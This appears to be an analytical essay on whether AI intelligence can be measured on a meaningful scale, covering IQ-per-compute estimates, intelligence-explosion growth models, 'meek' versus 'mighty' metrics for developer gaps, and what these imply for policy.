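The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a check that doesn't depend on how long benchmarks take to saturate. Raising a score from 10% to 90% takes about 55 index points on WeirdML and 21 on ARC-AGI. Within the Llama families, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 9 points, so the same rise takes 6.1 orders of magnitude of compute on WeirdML and 2.3 on ARC-AGI. If that rise corresponds to 50 IQ points, each order of magnitude adds only 8 IQ points based on WeirdML and 22 based on ARC-AGI. This calculation has the same problem of comparing whole benchmarks with single questions, and the Llama slope is uncertain.

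Models have also taken IQ tests. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project includes questions chosen to reduce the chance that models saw the answers in training. The best score on these questions rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that is also the gain for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

The post's author considers that figure a lower bound because AI skills are uneven. If a test is half verbal and half visual, a model that already gets every verbal question right can raise its score only on the visual half, even if it is improving at both. This argument is fair, but it also undermines the use of a single IQ for AI. One number is a useful summary for people because those who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others. The author expects future AI systems to be much further above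 people in mathematics and programming than in geology or creative writing.

Another reader thought that smaller versions of large models seemed less far behind than the post's estimate implied. In reply, the author cited TrackingAI scores of 130 for Claude Opus 5 and 113 for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus costs 2.5 times as much per token. If it also uses 2.5 times as much compute per token, the usual training recipe implies about six times the training compute, which gives roughly 21 IQ points per tenfold increase in training compute. But price is only a rough guide to compute, and developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which can make the smaller models better than their training compute would suggest.

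| Method | IQ points per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Post's central estimate | 50 | 18 |
| Post's full range | 25 to 100 | 9 to 36 |
| TrackingAI scores over time | 15 to 20 | 45 to 60 |
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | about 21 | about 43 |
| Widths of two benchmarks on Epoch's index | 8 to 22 | about 40 to 110 |

### People do not differ sixtyfold in hardware

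At the post's exchange rate, the 90-point gap between IQs of 55 and 145 corresponds to 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60. Human brains don't vary nearly that much. The standard deviation of cortical neuron counts is roughly 10% to 17%, so people three standard deviations above and below the average differ by a factor of about two to three. In each of three studies described in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the largest count was 2 to 2.5 times the smallest.

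The post acknowledges the problem and suggests two explanations. People may differ in how efficient their brains' algorithms are, in how well they have learned, or in what their genes provide from the start. Alternatively, IQ may depend mainly on the small share of neurons involved in conscious abstract thought, and that share may vary more than the total number of neurons.

The first explanation has some support. A commenter on *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a forum post about the same puzzle, lists the insulation around nerve fibres, the energy supply of cells and general health as factors that could affect intelligence. But if every such difference counts as *effective* compute, any gap in ability can be expressed as a gap in compute, whatever its cause. The claim that people span almost two orders of magnitude is then no longer a claim about their hardware. Researchers could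 test the second explanation by counting the relevant neurons, but they would first have to agree on which neurons are relevant.

### What would an IQ of 1,000 mean?

On the usual rank-based scale, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above average, which a bell curve predicts for about one person in 10⁴⁰. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, and no human population could be large enough for someone to rank that high.

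The post defines higher IQs by assuming that each further order of magnitude of effective compute continues to add 50 points. An IQ of 1,000 therefore means 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute than an IQ of 100. The figure is not independent evidence of how difficult such a system would be to build or what it could do.

The author also proposes a test based on contests, in which a mind with an IQ of 1,000 would reliably beat one of 900, which would reliably beat one of 800, and so on. At 50 points per order of magnitude of compute, each 100-point gap represents a hundredfold increase in compute. In games where playing strength grows as compute to the power 0.6, the mind with the higher IQ would win about 94% of the time. The contests could rank very capable systems without any human sample. However, they would measure only the ability to win those particular contests, and someone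 would have to show that other abilities increase at the same rate.

The physical part of the argument is the same whether 18 more orders of magnitude of compute would add 300 IQ points or 1,800. The author estimates that better processors could provide about 5 of these before ordinary computing reaches a basic limit on heat, and guesses that better algorithms could provide about 5 more. The remaining 8 would have to come mostly from using more energy and materials, and data centres already use around 1% of the world's electricity. If these estimates are right, an increase of 18 orders of magnitude is far out of reach for now.

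## Which conclusions survive a change of measure?

Eighteen more orders of magnitude of compute are out of reach for now, however many IQ points they would add. Most claims about the future of AI depend more on how intelligence is measured. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are the best-known case. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. Whether this loop would speed up or slow to a stop seems to depend on how intelligence grows with compute.

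Suppose that effective compute C feeds back into its own growth:

dC/dt = kC

If k is 1 per year, C grows about 2.7-fold each year. Intelligence then grows exponentially if it is defined as C, but linearly, by one unit a year, if it is defined as ln C. The same discoveries happen on the same dates under both definitions. Ord (2026) uses this example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to show that one course of events can fit different growth laws. Logarithmic returns therefore don't rule out an explosion without a further claim about what each unit of intelligence does.

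### What does one more unit do?

If each tenfold increase in C adds one unit of intelligence, as in Altman's rule, and C grows at a rate equal to the AI's research output, the outcome depends on how much an extra unit of intelligence raises that output.

| Effect of one more unit on research output | Growth of C over time | Growth of intelligence over time |
|---|---|---|
| adds a fixed amount | slightly faster than a straight line | ever slower |
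| multiplies it by 3.2 | as the square of time | ever slower |
| multiplies it by 10 | exponential | a straight line |
| multiplies it by 100 | infinite within a finite time | infinite at the same moment |

Intelligence is the logarithm of compute in every row, but only some of the rows describe a fizzle.

Yudkowsky describes and criticises the usual argument that AI self-improvement would fizzle out. In this argument, an AI that invests w units of mental work in improving itself gains log w units of intelligence. If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(w + log w), and the returns soon stop rising. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908 and the second is 6.915. Here, 6.9 units of intelligence count as 6.9 more units of work. If each unit instead doubled the AI's capacity for work, the first investment would raise that capacity about 120-fold.

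Yudkowsky argues against the fizzle by listing cases with different curves. Chess programs gained Elo steadily as their compute grew exponentially. Intel's spending on each generation of chips grew exponentially, but the chips' speed grew exponentially too, and at a faster rate. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers all returns on mental effort. That seems right, though part of the contrast comes from the units. Elo is a logarithmic scale and operations per second is not, so Intel's returns would also look logarithmic on a scale like Elo. For a feedback loop, the fact that speed outgrew spending matters more than the choice of units.

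*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions with too little support. According to *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, one target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the intelligence of artificial agents has been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad replies that fifty years of better hardware brought less than proportional gains. Both claims need a ratio scale of intelligence. The history of computer chess could support either claim, because progress was roughly linear in Elo and exponential in playing strength. Thorstad is right to ask for more support, since anyone who predicts a doubling should be able to say what quantity is doubling. But sublinear gains on some scale don't show that each further improvement is harder to find.

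The assumption of proportional growth doesn't guarantee an explosion either. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum post from the 2010s, defines an AI's intelligence as the quality of its software times the amount of its hardware. In its scenario, an AI matches the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research, and adds another year's worth of progress each year. On fixed hardware, its software would take about 55 years to double in quality.

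The post counts research from 2000, which a commenter pointed out is arbitrary. Counting from 1950 gives a doubling time of 90 years, and counting from 2060 gives 14 years. The forecast requires a true zero for software quality, which nobody has. Another commenter objected to the definition itself because, although twice the hardware may solve a problem twice as fast, a chicken's brain running 10,000 times faster would still not be a superhuman mind.

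*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that the rising cost of progress refutes the idea of an intelligence explosion, because AI companies' spending on compute has grown at least as fast as capability. This comparison requires a growth rate for capability. Capability as measured by METR's time horizon has grown slightly more slowly than training compute in some periods and much faster in others. The Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary zero, so it can't be used to calculate a percentage growth rate. The record of rising costs also comes from years when people did most of the research, so it is weak evidence about what would happen once AIs did it.

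*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) defines an explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms, which allows explosive growth in the number of AIs. A footnote states the assumption that links this to intelligence, which would also explode if it were an increasing, unbounded function of effective training compute. A logarithm meets that condition, but a percentage score doesn't because it can't exceed 100%.

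### Infinity and faster-than-exponential growth

If dC/dt = C², compute and its logarithm both reach infinity at the same definite date, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. Ord shows that any two measures give the same date as long as each grows without limit whenever the other does.

Whether growth is faster than exponential depends more on the choice of measure. If dC/dt = C ln C, compute overtakes every exponential curve, but ln C grows only exponentially. A report that AI progress is "super-exponential" therefore means little unless we know which scale was used.

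An infinite value on one measure can correspond to an ordinary value on a bounded one. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs between mistakes. If that time becomes infinite, the share of correct answers only reaches 100%. Similarly, an infinite METR time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

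Ord doubts that a real feedback loop could reach infinity, for a reason that doesn't depend on how intelligence is measured. If an AI takes 12 months to produce an improved successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into 24 months. But if every generation takes at least a month, at most 24 fit, and 24 finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Ord's argument rules out only a vertical asymptote, so growth could still be extremely fast.

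### Comparing growth rates

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that the level of AI technology "has no natural units" and tries to avoid the problem of scale by expressing the conditions for an explosion as ratios of growth rates.

The model has two such conditions. Efficiency and capability must each grow fast enough relative to research effort. Efficiency is the research output from each unit of compute on tasks that AI can do, and capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, how fast people finish the remaining tasks eventually limits progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks.

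Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold of 1. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45. In simulations that allow for uncertainty in the data, both figures exceed the threshold 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that this percentage is not the probability of an explosion.

The capability estimate depends on how much research work consists of tasks shorter than METR's time horizon, and doesn't treat hours as units of ability. In the model, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If we relabelled every task with the square of its length, the horizon would double twice as often, but each doubling would automate only 37% of the remaining work, so the same amount would be automated each year.

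The result holds under that relabelling, but it depends on the quality of the data and the model. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and uncertainty about that rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and assumes that AI never takes over all of the research.

### Altman on the value of intelligence

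After stating the logarithmic rule in *Three Observations*, Altman adds that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

Exponential growth in value would not by itself justify the spending on compute. If every tenfold increase in compute doubled the value of AI, value would grow as compute to the power 0.30, and eventually the next increase would cost more than it was worth. To keep pace with compute, value would have to grow tenfold each time. "Super-exponential" growth means that the multiplier itself rises without limit, so it eventually passes ten. That would justify the spending, but the essay gives no figures to show that value grows this way.

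Altman's two claims together relate value directly to compute, and that relation stays the same whatever scale we use for intelligence. If we used the word "intelligence" for compute itself, intelligence would grow linearly with compute instead of logarithmically, and value would rise less steeply with intelligence, but investors would face the same returns.

### Meek and mighty metrics

The choice of measure also affects predictions about who will have the best AI. Fogelson and colleagues compare a rich developer, who spends exponentially more on training every year, with one on a fixed budget. The second developer still benefits from cheaper chips and better algorithms. (Altman's essay says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year.) Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of b each year for the rich developer and by a smaller factor a for the other, with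 both factors above 1. If they start with the same compute C₀, then after t years the gap between them on a metric P is

gap = P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

A metric is "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero for every choice of a, b and C₀, so that models trained with less compute eventually catch up. Otherwise it is "mighty". These definitions apply to metrics that change smoothly with compute and never fall as compute rises.

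Fogelson and colleagues prove that every metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. An unbounded metric is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning P(C)/log log C tends to zero. This second result assumes that the metric's slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. They also prove that a metric's classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

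If two developers' compute grows as aᵗ and bᵗ, the logarithms are t log a and t log b, so the gap between them on a logarithmic scale grows in proportion to time. Taking logarithms again gives log t + log log a and log t + log log b. The log t terms cancel, so the gap is constant. The gap closes under any well-behaved metric that grows more slowly, which makes the double logarithm the boundary. Few useful metrics grow that slowly. With base-10 logarithms, increasing compute from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ operations raises log log C by only 1.

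Altman's logarithmic rule therefore has large consequences. A developer whose compute grows faster than its rivals' keeps pulling ahead for as long as that difference in growth lasts, even though the gain from each tenfold increase in compute may seem modest.

### The same lead on two metrics

Suppose both developers start with models that succeed on half of their tasks, and that the error rate falls as C^(−0.154), where C is effective compute. Suppose also that effective compute grows twelvefold a year for the rich developer and fourfold for the other.

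| Years | Success rate, rich developer | Success rate, fixed budget | Gap in percentage points | Gap in orders of magnitude of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 74% | 10 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 98.9% | 94.1% | 4.8 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 99.98% | 99.3% | 0.7 | 1.47 |

After 20 years the two models' success rates are almost equal, but the cheaper model makes about 30 times as many errors. Whether it has caught up therefore depends on whether we measure progress by success rate or by how many orders of magnitude errors have fallen.

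Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. This engineer will eventually see little reason to pay for the better model. The other wants to hand over the longest task the AI can finish with a tolerable risk of failure, and will keep benefiting from the better model.

The delay between the developers is the same on both metrics, because relabelling the scores doesn't change when each developer reaches a given level. With these growth rates, the fixed-budget developer takes 1.8 times as long to reach any level, so it matches the rich developer's year-5 results in year 9 and the year-10 results in year 18. Real delays have been much shorter. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that cheaper models with downloadable weights have often matched expensive proprietary ones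 within a year.

### What this means for policy

The theorems describe the very long run. On a meek metric, the gap usually grows before it shrinks, as in the table, and the leaders may hold a large advantage for years. They may also keep their best methods secret, which would slow everyone else down. But their compute can keep growing exponentially only if their revenue grows fast enough to pay for it.

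Some rewards depend only on which model ranks first. If a government gives a contract to the model with the highest score, the richest developer can keep winning it with a tiny lead. The theorems don't cover such cases, because the reward depends on several models at once.

Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right policy depends on which kind of metric reflects the stakes. Restricting a rival country's access to chips could preserve a lasting gap on a mighty metric but would only delay the rival on a meek one. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, many cheap models may eventually cross that threshold, and rules that cover only a few leading companies would then not be enough. But if the danger depends on how many computers an attacker can break into, or how quickly, the leaders' advantage may last.

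The threshold case is easier to reason about because it needs only an ordinal scale. A model either can guide the novice or can't, so nobody has to decide how much more capable the next model is.

Expected harm can also grow while the percentage of harmful responses falls. Suppose the rate of harmful behaviour halves every year, but the damage from each incident triples because models become more capable. Models would look safer on a benchmark every year, while the expected harm would rise by 50% a year.

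### Does anyone have an interval scale?

Fogelson and colleagues ask analysts to choose metrics that match what people care about. A more sceptical view is that no current measure of AI is an interval scale of general capability, so the question of how fast capability grows has no good answer yet.

A test score is evidence of general ability only if the score reflects the skill being tested and that skill reflects the ability we care about. Even when these relationships are loose, scores can support a ranking, but they don't show how much better one performer is than another. Someone who types faster is probably a better secretary, other things being equal, but a secretary who types twice as fast is not twice as good, even though words per minute is a ratio scale.

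AI measures have the same weakness. Playing strength, prediction loss and task length are well defined, but equal steps in them need not be equal steps in general ability. The distances on Epoch's index also depend on an assumed curve.

Better statistics would not remove the problem. Epoch could drop the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, but the scores would then give little more than a ranking. If it instead used only benchmarks with equal slopes, each additional point on the index would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every benchmark. The index would then be a real interval scale for answering benchmark questions, but its relation to other kinds of work would still be unknown.

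Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature and solved it, but sceptics think AI is a harder case. Equal steps on one thermometer fluid's scale were nearly equal on another's, whereas the same AI progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on another. Early scientists could also check their thermometers against melting ice and boiling water, while AI researchers keep replacing their tests as models improve.

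This scepticism has limits, because people can sometimes judge which of two improvements is larger, as well as which of two models is better. Hardly anyone would accept that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI, even though measuring ability by time horizon in hours implies it. Such judgements can rule out some scales of ability, but many remain possible.

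### The case for the simplest description

Defenders of the logarithm reply that it describes the data more simply, because benchmark S-curves have similar widths on a logarithmic compute axis. If 30 curves had exactly the same width, describing them would take 31 numbers (a midpoint for each curve and one shared width) instead of the 60 needed to list every midpoint and width separately. The shorter description is also more useful because it predicts how the next benchmark will behave.

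This is a strong argument for plotting compute logarithmically, even though the widths of real benchmarks vary several-fold. It is weaker as an argument about intelligence. If M is the compute at which a model gets half the answers right, the shared pattern is

odds of a right answer = (C/M)ˢ

where s sets the width of every curve. Taking logarithms gives s(ln C − ln M), which contains the same information and is just as short. One version describes ability as a power of compute and the other as its logarithm. Simplicity alone can't decide between them.

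### Measuring what users value

Another option is to give up on a general scale and measure how much people value each improvement. Fogelson and colleagues recommend this and single out revenue from AI as especially important. Like a count of translated documents, revenue can be compared without a theory of intelligence.

Revenue can still be misleading. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold and customers buy five times as much, revenue halves even though customers get more work done. Revenue also leaves out harm to people who aren't customers, and it may not rise until years after a model becomes capable because firms take time to reorganise their work.

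The amount customers would pay for a model is closer to what they gain from it. If a firm would pay £5,000 a month more for a new model than for the old one, the improvement is worth £5,000 a month to that firm, whatever the models' scores. This value differs between users. A drug company might pay ten times as much for a model that can find one more treatment, while a call centre whose current model already handles every question would pay nothing extra. For the same increase in compute, value rises steeply for the drug company but has levelled off for the call centre.
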